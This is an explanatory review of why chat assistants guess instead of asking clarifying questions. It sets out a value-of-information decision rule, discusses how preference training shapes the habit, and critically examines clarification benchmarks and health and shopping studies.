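# Why chat assistants guess instead of asking clarifying questions

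## What a clarifying question is and when it is worth asking

Many requests to chat assistants have more than one plausible reading. The assistant can choose a reading itself, or it can ask a clarifying question, before or instead of answering, to find out which one the user intends. Assistants rarely ask. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found clarifications in about 2% of assistant turns. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why assistants guess instead.

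A single word is enough to cause the problem. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, put the request "Who is the highest paid football player?" to three assistants on one day in May 2024. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, at around €200 million a year each. Gemini named Joe Burrow, the quarterback of the Cincinnati Bengals, at $55 million. Claude 3 Sonnet named Kylian Mbappé. None of them asked which sport the user had in mind. They could have replied in any of four ways:

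- a silent guess: "Cristiano Ronaldo, at around €200 million a year";
- a guess with the assumption stated: "Taking football to mean soccer, Cristiano Ronaldo";
- an answer for each reading: "In soccer, Cristiano Ronaldo; in the NFL, Joe Burrow";
- a clarifying question: "Do you mean soccer or American football?"

Everything on that list except the question is a direct answer, meaning a reply that answers without first asking the user anything. It can be hard to tell a silent guess from a stated one. Gemini's reply mentioned the NFL and Claude's put "(soccer)" after "football", so an attentive reader could tell which sport each had picked, though neither reply presented it as a choice.

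### Ambiguous and underspecified requests, clarifying and follow-up questions

The football request is ambiguous because it has two plausible readings that call for different answers. An underspecified request is clear enough but leaves out a detail the answer depends on. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers.

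Underspecified requests are harder to ask about. With football, the assistant can put both readings into the question, but with a missing detail it must first choose which of many gaps to ask about. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating, or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the image is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more, but the user hasn't mentioned a catalogue. A question about a missing detail still counts as a clarifying question because, as with football, the assistant does not know what the user wants.

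A follow-up question, unlike a clarifying question, seeks more information once the listener has understood the request. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with conversations between people. In one, a student of English tells a teacher about being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks a clarifying question, "Oh, like a head girl?", to check what the student meant. In another, an emotional-support chat, someone leaving for a new position says that their friends at work are upset about it, and the supporter asks whether the person is happy about the move. This is a follow-up question because the supporter has understood and wants to hear more.

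One rough test for a clarifying question is to put "O.K." in front of it. "O.K., are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, but "O.K., do you mean a head girl?" sounds odd, because the speaker has just claimed to understand. The test does not settle every case. When Shaikh and colleagues labelled conversations by hand for their 2025 study, much of their early disagreement was about whether a question was clarifying, and they resolved it only after a round of discussion. Any measured rate of clarifying questions therefore depends a little on how the annotators made that distinction.

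### The choice as a calculation

Asking has a price and so does guessing. To compare the two, let the right answer, delivered at once, be worth 1 to the user. Let *p* be the chance that the likeliest reading is the right one. Let *r* be the cost of repairing a wrong guess: the user reads a useless answer, explains what they meant and waits for another. Let *q* be the cost of a question, which the user has to read and reply to before getting anything. An assistant that guesses loses *r* whenever the guess is wrong, which on average comes to (1 − *p*)*r*. An assistant that asks loses *q* every time. It should therefore ask when

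*q* < (1 − *p*)*r*.

Suppose *r* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1, and seven in ten people who send the football request mean soccer. The expected loss from guessing soccer is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. That is more than 0.1, so the assistant should ask. Now suppose the user mentioned a Champions League match two messages earlier, which raises *p* to 0.9. The expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the assistant should answer without asking. The break-even point is *p* = 1 − *q*/*r*, which is 0.8 here. At *p* = 0.9, guessing is the right choice even though one user in ten will get an answer about the wrong sport.

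The three quantities correspond closely to those Dong and colleagues identify: the ambiguity of the request, the risk in the task and the effort a question requires from the user. Their experiments include an animal guessing game, in which a correct guess is worth 1, and a medical diagnosis task, in which it is worth 10. If the stakes in the football example were also ten times higher (*r* = 5), the break-even point would rise from 0.8 to 0.98. An assistant that is 90% sure should therefore answer the trivia question directly but ask the patient a clarifying question first.

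The rule as written holds only if the question resolves the doubt, and many questions do not. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) discusses a technical forum post by someone who wants help configuring environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking the make of the person's wifi card is not, because it is unlikely to bear on the problem. Asking whether they run one exact kernel build is no better, because a "no" leaves the helper about where they started. If a question resolves the doubt only six times in ten, its benefit at *p* = 0.7 falls from 0.15 to 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking.

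A question also has to serve the user better than the other direct answers would. Two names in two sports fit on one line, and reading the extra name surely takes the user less time than answering a question and waiting for the reply. So for the football request, answering both readings may well be the best reply of the four. Questions become more attractive when there are many readings or when each needs a long answer, as with a request for a travel plan or a cover letter.

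A more general reason to guess is that correcting a wrong guess is often no harder than answering a question. A user who wanted soccer and got Joe Burrow can type "soccer", which takes about as much effort as replying to a question would have. If *r* is no larger than *q*, the rule never recommends asking, whatever *p* is. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built the possibility of correction into a method that prompts a language model to estimate the value of asking and the value of acting, and asks only if asking has the higher value. They tested two versions on ambiguous questions. In one, the assistant's answer ended the conversation. In the other, the user could correct it, so a wrong guess could draw out the same information as a question. With corrections available, the method asked fewer questions,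 and the total number of questions and corrections also fell on the small model where they compared totals.

But the user in that experiment was simulated by a language model that was given the user's intent and designed to correct any answer that didn't address it. The experiment also tested an inattentive version. Real people often ask about things they don't know, and they can't always tell when an answer addresses a different reading of their question. For example, AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions that annotators checked for ambiguity, includes a question about which season Meredith and Derek get married in on *Grey's Anatomy*. The annotators list both season 5 and season 7 as answers. A viewer who is thinking of one wedding but gets the season of the other has no reason to object.

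If the user never notices a wrong guess, no repair takes place, and *r* should be replaced by *w*, the harm of leaving with the wrong answer. For a television wedding, *w* may be close to zero, and even smaller than *r*, so the assistant should guess more freely. For a filing deadline or the dose of a medicine, *w* can be far larger than *r*. With *w* = 2 and *p* = 0.9, the expected harm of guessing is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the assistant should now ask where before it should have answered. Even if half of all users catch the error, the average is 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.125, which is still more than the bother of a question.

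Stating the assumption is useful when the user might not notice a wrong guess, because it adds only a few words to the reply and gives the user a chance to catch the error. Unnoticed errors also distort estimates of the harm from wrong guesses when those estimates rely on conversation logs, because the user does not complain or rephrase and the exchange looks like a success.

### Value of information

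The reasoning is much older than chat assistants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace it to a 1961 book on statistical decisions by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. The classic problem is whether to pay for an experiment before acting. The experiment is worth the improvement it can be expected to bring to the decision, and a question to a user works the same way:

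value of a question = Σ P(*y*) · max E[*U* | *y*] − max E[*U*].

*y* runs over the answers the user might give, P(*y*) is the probability of each, *U* is how much the assistant's reply is worth to the user, and each "max" picks the best reply given what the assistant knows at that point. In the football example, the first term is 1 because the assistant gets it right after the user answers. The second is 1 − (1 − *p*)*r*, so the difference is (1 − *p*)*r*. Subtracting *q* gives the earlier rule.

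Leaving aside the time and effort of asking, this value cannot in theory fall below zero, because the assistant could always ignore the answer and reply as it would have done anyway. But it can easily be zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that a question has no positive value if the answer doesn't change the system's beliefs, its permissions or the worth of its options. So a question can remove plenty of uncertainty and still be a waste of time, as the question about the wood would be if the breakfast picture were meant to sell cereal.

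User interface research took up the idea in the 1990s. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a scheduling helper for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment or see the calendar. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with its best guess filled in. Horvitz assigned each option one utility if the user wanted the service and another if not. Asking typically does less harm than acting when the service is unwanted, and is slightly worse than acting when it is wanted. This gives two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

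In a chat the user has already requested something, so doing nothing is not an option and only one threshold remains, between asking and acting. In the football example it is 0.8. Horvitz also let how bad a mistake is vary with the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on other work, so the program needs more confidence before it acts.

Rao and Daumé applied the calculation to free-text questions. They collected about 77,000 posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, each with a reader's clarifying question and the answer it received. They trained a neural network to score a candidate question by summing, over possible answers, the probability of the answer times the usefulness of the post with that answer added. Their formula leaves out the burden of asking and the value of the post as it stands. These omissions don't affect the ranking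 of equally burdensome questions, but a system can't use the score alone to decide whether to ask at all.

Rao and Daumé found that most posts had several good questions. When pairs of experts picked the best of ten candidate questions for a post, their agreement was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure rose to 0.87 when Rao and Daumé also counted a pair as agreeing if one expert's best question was at least acceptable to the other.

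People seem to weigh their uncertainty against the downsides of each response, roughly as the theory recommends. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could name one kind of drink, list everything, or ask what the customer wanted. Participants asked more when the customer's taste was uncertain and the list was long. When the list was short, they handled the uncertainty by listing every drink.

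The researchers' model explains this through expected regret, which is how much worse the best direct answer is likely to do than an answer given with full information. In the fitted model, reciting the list carries a loss of 0.11 when the list is short and 0.32 when it is long. Giving only the likelier partial answer has a 0.49 chance of missing with an uncertain customer and a 0.17 chance otherwise. The expected regret is the smaller of these two losses. It is 0.32 for the long list with an uncertain customer, above the model's tipping point for asking of 0.18, and at most 0.17 in every other condition.

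A second experiment fits the formula less well. In it, 118 participants rated how likely they would be to ask a question after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two cabinets instead of one, but a third cabinet did not raise them further. Making mistakes more serious, for instance by having participants imagine breaking down a door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4.5 points. Participants therefore gave the severity of an error far less weight than its probability, although the formula weights them equally, perhaps because the consequences were imaginary.

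### Where an assistant's habits come from

Whether a chat assistant asks or guesses usually depends on what it learned in training, not on a rule its developers programmed. Training has three main stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. That text includes many people asking each other what they mean, so the model can produce a clarifying question. But it is not yet an assistant, and it may continue a request with another request instead of a reply.

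Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies written by people or another model. If nearly all of these replies answer straight away, the model learns to do the same, even when the request is unclear.

Preference training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that people or models ranked higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the rankings to train a reward model to score how good a reply is, then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the rankings without a separate reward model.

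In the standard procedure, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, an annotator reads the conversation so far and ranks several candidates for the assistant's next reply. This produces single-turn labels, which are preferences based only on that reply and not on how the conversation continues. Starling, a reward model Zhang and colleagues tested, was trained on more than 3.8 million of these labels. An annotator who compares "Joe Burrow" with "Do you mean soccer or American football?" can see that the question delays the answer. The annotator can't see the user's reply to the question, or their irritation at reading about the wrong sport, because either would come a turn later.

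## How often assistants ask in real conversations and in tests

### Counts from conversation logs

The figure of 2% comes from logs of real use. Shaikh and colleagues took most of their conversations from WildChat, a public collection released in 2024. Its users got free access to several OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. The researchers sampled one non-toxic English conversation per user, 55,344 in all. They added 13,100 conversations from Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which also ran on OpenAI models. For comparison, they used 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which one person has a set task, such as finding a hotel, and another plays an automated assistant.

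Following the method of *Grounding Gaps*, the researchers wrote a prompt with examples and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label every turn as a clarification, a follow-up, a correction of the other speaker and so on. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled 30 dialogues (108 messages) by hand. After discussion, their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.71. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.75 against the hand labels on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops when a labeller misses cases or flags false ones. It scored 0.67 on clarifications alone, but the hand-labelled set had only seven of them.

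Seven examples are weak support for a figure as small as 2%. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged one turn in a hundred as a clarifying question, half of those it counted would be false. If it missed as many clarifying questions as it caught, the true rate would be closer to 4%. In either case the assistants rarely asked, but ratios calculated from the 2% figure are unreliable.

The study's headline finding, that people clarify three times as often as language models, compares users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, with assistants, which did so in 2%. Users and assistants do different jobs. A user who asks "What did you mean by that?" may be struggling with a long answer, while an assistant asks about a request that is often a single line. MultiWOZ allows a fairer comparison because its assistants were people. They clarified in 2% of their turns, the same as the models.

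That match is weak evidence by itself because it rests on so few questions. The MultiWOZ sample has 980 messages by the paper's count, and if half were the assistants', 2% is about ten questions. The count may be too low, since it works out at exactly two messages per dialogue in all three collections. Some of the human assistants' clarifying questions may also have been labelled as something else. "What price range would you like?" is about a missing detail, which makes it a clarifying question in the sense used here, but a labeller could easily call it a follow-up. People and models differed more in follow-ups. Users of the OpenAI models asked 15.6 times as many as the assistants did, while users in MultiWOZ asked only 1.7 times as many.

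A low rate of clarifying questions is a fault only when the requests called for them. The human assistants in MultiWOZ asked as rarely as the OpenAI models, but their users corrected them or reworded a request in only about 7% of user turns, compared with about 23% for users of the OpenAI models. These corrections are better evidence of a fault than the clarification rate is. Some WildChat users also abandoned a conversation and started again. In 10.7% of sessions, the user opened by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

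Unasked questions explain only part of this. In one of the study's examples, a user wrote, "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python". A clarifying question could have prevented that correction, but not a complaint that the code crashed. The researchers warn that differences between the three collections make them difficult to compare directly.

Instead of asking, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants in MultiWOZ. Shaikh and colleagues group these over-long replies with clarifications because both make a misunderstanding less likely. For example, an assistant that responds to "Write a story" with both a plan and a story has covered two readings of the request. The user then has more to read, even if the request was clear.

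Corrections also came in clusters. The chance that a user's turn was a correction, a rewording or a restart was 0.12 at the start of a WildChat conversation and 0.30 right after another such turn. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. The researchers read this as early failures causing later ones. The pattern fits equally well with some tasks being hard and some users particular, so that trouble on one turn predicts trouble on the next. Turns that signalled understanding clustered too, with their chance in WildChat rising from 0.32 to 0.47 after an earlier one. Showing that a question at the start would have prevented the later corrections would require comparing similar conversations with and without one.

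### RIFTS: requests that led to trouble

Shaikh and colleagues built the RIFTS benchmark from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat to separate requests that need a clarifying question from those that don't. They first trained a forecaster, a version of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from the user's message alone, without the assistant's reply, whether the user's next message will correct the assistant, ask what it meant, follow up, or do none of these. The idea is that a request such as "write me a resume" leaves out so much that the user will have to write again whatever the assistant sends.

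Predicting this is hard. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the forecaster scored 0.61, and GPT-4o-mini, prompted with examples, scored 0.51.

For the benchmark, the researchers kept the messages on which a forecaster had been right and was most confident, with roughly equal numbers of four kinds based on what the user did next. If the user corrected the assistant or asked what it meant, as with "I need to remove a heart" and "What causes tailbone pain?", the assistant should ask a clarifying question. If the user followed up, the assistant should ask a follow-up question first. If the user did none of these, as with a request to convert one data type to another in the programming language Rust, the assistant should simply answer.

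The test covered seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They averaged 23%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 27%. The researchers compare this with the 33% that choosing at random among the three kinds of reply would score. A program that never asks anything is a more telling comparison. It would score 24%, because 139 of the 578 messages in the test portion need no question. The models scored about the same because they also rarely took the initiative when they should have. They correctly held back on 96% of the clear requests but took the right initiative on only 2.2% of the others.

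The researchers also tried using the forecaster as a remedy. When it predicts trouble, it adds an instruction to ask the appropriate kind of question. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54%, twice the score of the best unaided model. That is only about four points better than a program that met every message with a clarifying question, which would score 50% because half the test messages call for one. The test was also easy for the forecaster, because the messages had been selected as those on which forecasters trained in the same way made their most confident predictions. It would make more mistakes on ordinary messages.

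The labels have another problem. RIFTS treats a user coming back as proof that the assistant should have asked a clarifying question. But "What causes tailbone pain?" can be answered directly, with a short list of causes and the signs that call for a doctor. In another message, the user asks for a prediction for a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion, which an assistant without current information can't supply, however many questions it asks. So the 2.2% overstates the fault. The fault is still real, because the benchmark also includes snippets of code with no instruction, and an assistant can do little with those except ask.

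### Requests written to be ambiguous

Other researchers avoid the problem of labels by putting together their own sets of ambiguous requests. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,020 of them, such as "Help me write a report". Language models wrote many of the requests, others came from existing collections, and two annotators checked them. Each request starts six short dialogues, and in each one a simulated user replies differently to a clarifying question. One user gives a precise answer, and another refuses to answer and may tell the assistant to get on with it. In both cases the assistant should go ahead and answer the request. The other four replies are vague, off topic, contradictory or factually wrong, and the assistant should ask another question.

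At every turn, the model must either ask or answer. Luo and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model asked, calculated from the accuracies they report. A perfect model would have 100 in the first two columns and 0 in the last two.

| Model | First turn | After an unhelpful reply | After a precise reply | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
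| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 81 | 31 | 59 |
| o3 | 72 | 68 | 44 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 93 | 51 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 94 | 63 | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87 | 45 | 3 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79 | 74 | 6 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 84 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 | 88 | 30 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65 | 83 | 30 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 74 | 32 | 51 |

The rates in the first column are far higher than 2%. Llama 3.1 70B chose to ask a clarifying question for about 83% of these requests, but in RIFTS it asked one for fewer than 1% of the messages that supposedly needed it. The requests in RIFTS are less reliably ambiguous, but much of the gap must still come from the form of the test. ClarifyMT-Bench offers asking as one of two options, whereas in RIFTS, as in an ordinary chat, the model gets no reminder that it could ask.

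Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, which is true of the first turn, where the average model answered 23% of the requests it should have asked about. On the second turn, the models mostly erred by asking too much. They wrongly stopped asking after 22% of unhelpful replies, but they asked again after 34% of precise replies and 56% of refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked most readily on the first turn, asked again after 86% of refusals.

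Their other conclusion, that models get worse as a dialogue goes on, seems to rest partly on how the turns were scored. Published accuracy falls from an average of 77% on the first turn to 54% on the second and 49% on the third, but the second-turn figures look cumulative, counting a dialogue as correct only when both decisions were correct. For all ten models, they match the first-turn accuracy multiplied by the second-turn accuracy in the paper's separate breakdown by type of user, to within one percentage point. A score calculated this way would almost inevitably fall. Taken alone, the second-turn decisions were right 71% of the time, a modest drop from 77%, and Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 improved.

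The third-turn figures leave out the precise and the refusing users, so they are not comparable with the second-turn figures either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 score higher on the third turn than on the second, although the paper's text describes an even steeper decline. Qwen 2.5 7B is the clearest case of a model that stops asking. It asked a clarifying question in response to about 87% of the original requests but fewer than half of the unhelpful replies.

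The paper also proposes a remedy, ClarifyAgent, which splits the decision into several steps, including one where the model predicts which of six types of user it is talking to. ClarifyAgent raised the second-turn accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 71% to 88%. However, the benchmark uses the same six types to generate the replies and determine the right choice, so the method relies on information about how the test was built. Real people who are vague or change their minds may not fit these types as neatly.

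An older benchmark, *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), tests whether models can tell if a query is ambiguous, which is a simpler task. It has about 12,000 queries, a little over half of them clear. The ambiguous ones range from "When did he land on the moon?", where "he" could be anyone, to "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", which leaves out what the mother likes. *CLAMBER* tested three versions of Llama 2, the open model Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT at the time.

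GPT-3.5 was the best at telling ambiguous queries from clear ones, but its accuracy averaged only 54% across several ways of prompting it, compared with 50% for random guessing. The smaller models tended to call nearly everything ambiguous, including clear queries. GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake with queries that contradicted themselves, and 82% of its errors there consisted of calling them clear. Zhang, Qin and colleagues suspected that its training pushed it to answer everything.

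The models then wrote clarifying questions, and human judges found about half of GPT-3.5's helpful. About half of the unhelpful questions about missing details asked for the wrong detail. These models are now several generations old, so the results aren't reliable evidence about current ones. They do show that an assistant can fail by misjudging which requests need a question or by asking a useless one, as well as by not asking.

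### Health questions

Guessing is risky in health conversations because the stakes are high and people tend to leave out important details. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes controlled studies in which language models identified medical conditions accurately when given written scenarios directly. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the same models, performance fell by more than half, to the level of people with no model. *Towards Better Health Conversations* attributes the gap to users' difficulty supplying the necessary context.

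According to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), chatbots, with rare exceptions, tried to answer patients' questions immediately instead of asking for more context. Practically every reply failed to take a history, meaning the questions a doctor asks about symptoms and past illnesses. Reviewers marked this as a fault only where it made the reply problematic, and it was still the most common fault they found. This is better evidence than a raw rate of asking, because it excludes cases where the chatbot guessed and the reply was not problematic as a result.

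The largest test in this area is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a reply gains or loses points for each criterion it meets. One of the test's seven themes is context-seeking, which *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes as a test of whether the model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them.

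The scoring also covers the opposite mistake, asking for context the assistant doesn't need. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a clinician whose patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is deteriorating fast. A reply to that clinician earns five points for being relevant and not seeking unnecessary context. A high score on this part of the benchmark therefore reflects good judgement about when to ask rather than frequent asking.

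Ravichandran and colleagues report that DR. INFO scored 0.62 out of 1 for "context seeking" on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations, against 0.68 overall. DR. INFO is a clinical product that their own company sells, so its score is weak evidence about general chat assistants.

The published scores for models released in 2026 are less specific. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) picked out the 610 conversations about mental health and tested 20 models on them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The top five all scored between 0.61 and 0.63, too close to separate. Each score combines every criterion, from accuracy to tone, so a model could reach 0.62 whether it asked many questions or almost none.

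Some medical tests require the model to ask questions, with mixed results. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), models interview simulated patients built from health records. Most models tended not to ask about the patient's past medical history, and when an answer was unclear, they often moved on without clarifying it.

### Finding the intended task: models of 2026

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of recent models. A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions by someone who can't see the whole situation, and here the hidden part is what the user wants. Models recovered the intended task 22–32% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

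In each conversation, a language model plays a user who wants a particular Amazon product, piece of professional work or programming job. The user opens with a vague request and reveals more as the conversation goes on. For example, a user who wants a toy excavator begins with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can talk for up to 15 turns and decides when to start on the task. It then ranks 15 candidates and succeeds if the right one comes first. Picking at random would succeed about 7% of the time.

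Dai and colleagues tested 14 models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and several sizes of Qwen3.5. They turned the models' reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, which may have reduced some models' scores. With the vaguest requests, the average success rate was 22% for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for programming. Inability to do the task can't explain the shopping result, because all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% at ranking products when the researchers spelled out what the shopper wanted.

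The human success rate of 48% comes from a different, easier test. Fifty people played the assistant, using a total of five shopping items, and their simulated users began with the clearest kind of request instead of the vaguest. The comparable model results, on those same items, are 37% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the typical model. The gap between people and GLM-5.1 is small enough to be due to chance, given standard errors of 7 and 6 points.

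Five items are also too few to represent shopping in general. Qwen3.5-35B found the right product for 54% of the vaguest requests in the full shopping set, but for only 29% of the clearer requests in the five-item set. A single item can greatly affect the result. Half the models picked the right dog treats every time, while people did so two-thirds of the time. Nearly every model failed every time on the travel mug.

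People did worse than all 14 models on another of the study's measures, which gives partial credit for ranking the right product near the top and subtracts a little for each turn. People scored 0.64, and the models scored between 0.70 and 1.10. The claim that people outperform every model therefore holds only for first choices on these five products.

A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence that the problem was the models' questions. Dai and colleagues showed the models transcripts of the human assistants' conversations and had them rank the candidates again. The typical model's success rate rose from 25% to 49.5%, about the same as the human assistants' rate. The models could evidently work out what the user wanted when a person had asked the questions.

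Longer conversations were not enough on their own to produce good results. With the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 committed to an answer after about two turns, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model continued for six to nine. Yet both did badly at shopping, with similar success rates of 13% and 16%. GPT-5.4 does not always stop so early, since it continued for 10 turns or more in a separate run with clearer requests.

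All these figures depend on the simulated user. To check the simulation, the researchers had 25 real people talk to each of three models about something they had already bought. The models found the product 41% of the time with real people and 42% with simulated users. But the real people knew exactly what they wanted, while the vaguest requests, which produced the 22–32% figures, came from simulated users who didn't yet know. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check those requests against real people.

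Dai and colleagues also measured how confident the models were. The smallest Qwen3.5 model ended 53% of its shopping conversations both wrong and relatively confident, with most of its probability on a few of the 15 products. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for ranking the right product high in few turns. Training cut that share to 19% but raised the success rate only from 15% to 24%, so the main change was that the model was more often unsure when it was wrong.

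## Whether models notice ambiguity, and what prompting changes

An assistant that guesses may have failed to detect that a request was ambiguous, or it may have detected the ambiguity and answered anyway. If a model can already tell ambiguous requests from clear ones, a different prompt might be enough to make it ask clarifying questions. Otherwise, it would have to learn the difference before its questions were very useful.

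Much of the evidence comes from AmbigQA, the collection that includes the question about the wedding on *Grey's Anatomy*. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) built it from 14,042 questions in an existing question-answering benchmark. The task is to find every plausible answer to a question and write a more specific version of the question for each. They found that more than half of the benchmark's questions were ambiguous. Often the ambiguity isn't apparent from the wording. To notice it in the *Grey's Anatomy* question, for example, a reader has to know that there was more than one wedding.

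### The same question, for an answer and for a judgement

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. They prompted each model to answer every question and, in a separate prompt, to judge whether the question was ambiguous and list its interpretations if so. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, marked which answers contained a clarifying question. The table shows the results as percentages. The figures for clear questions flagged as ambiguous are calculated from the reported accuracies.

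| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
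| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models flagged between 60% and 80% of the 575 ambiguous ones. When asked to answer those questions, no model sought clarification on more than 5% of them, and the average was 1.2%. GPT-4.1 flagged 434 and sought clarification on two.

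The paper's title describes this as knowing but not showing, but the second column suggests that the models know much less than that implies. Qwen2.5 14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones as ambiguous, about what it would have scored by flagging 70% of questions at random. Across all ten models, the averages are 62% and 49%. GPT-4o even flagged 65% of the rewritten questions, which annotators had worded to allow only one reading.

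GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, flagging ambiguous questions about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. If GPT-4.1 had acted on its judgements, its clarification rate would also have been 24 points higher on ambiguous questions, but the actual difference was 0.3 points. Part of the claim therefore holds, since GPT-4.1 detects some ambiguity and answers anyway. GPT-4 flagged only 15% of the ambiguous questions, so failure to notice the ambiguity is enough to explain most of its guesses.

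Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them just as often when requests were clear as when they were ambiguous. Sonnet asked fewer but was more selective, seeking clarification on 13 ambiguous requests and one clear one.

Su and Cardie also ran both tests with Wikipedia passages supplied alongside each question, roughly like the results an assistant with web search would have. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Sonnet's clarification rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. They suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable, because the passages also made most models more likely to call a question clear.

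That extra readiness to answer was mostly justified. With the passages, false flags on clear questions fell by 11 points on average, while correct flags on ambiguous ones fell by only 3. The gap between the two rates widened in nine of the ten models. The models got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones but asked for clarification less often, which supports the paper's title better than its headline figures do.

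### What the low rates leave out

The clarification rates are low partly because the models were prompted to answer. Su and Cardie don't print the prompt's wording, so it is hard to tell how firmly it ruled out clarifying questions. Models asked far more often in ClarifyMT-Bench, where asking was one of two options.

One result in the appendix suggests that the wording was not the only obstacle. The appendix lists accuracies for runs with a setting called "refuse if ambiguous", which the paper does not explain. If the setting told the models to refuse ambiguous questions, they mostly did not. GPT-4.1 judged three-quarters of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, so refusing those would have left it with at most a quarter right. It got 52% right, compared with 53% without the setting.

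The scoring also counted replies that stated their assumption or answered every reading as plain answers, the same as silent guesses. This matters particularly for AmbigQA. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, sorted a sample of its ambiguities by cause and found that 44% came from questions with several valid answers, such as "When did west germany win the world cup?" An assistant could ask "Which time?", but listing the three years would be better. The test would not credit a model that did this with noticing the ambiguity or showing it to the user.

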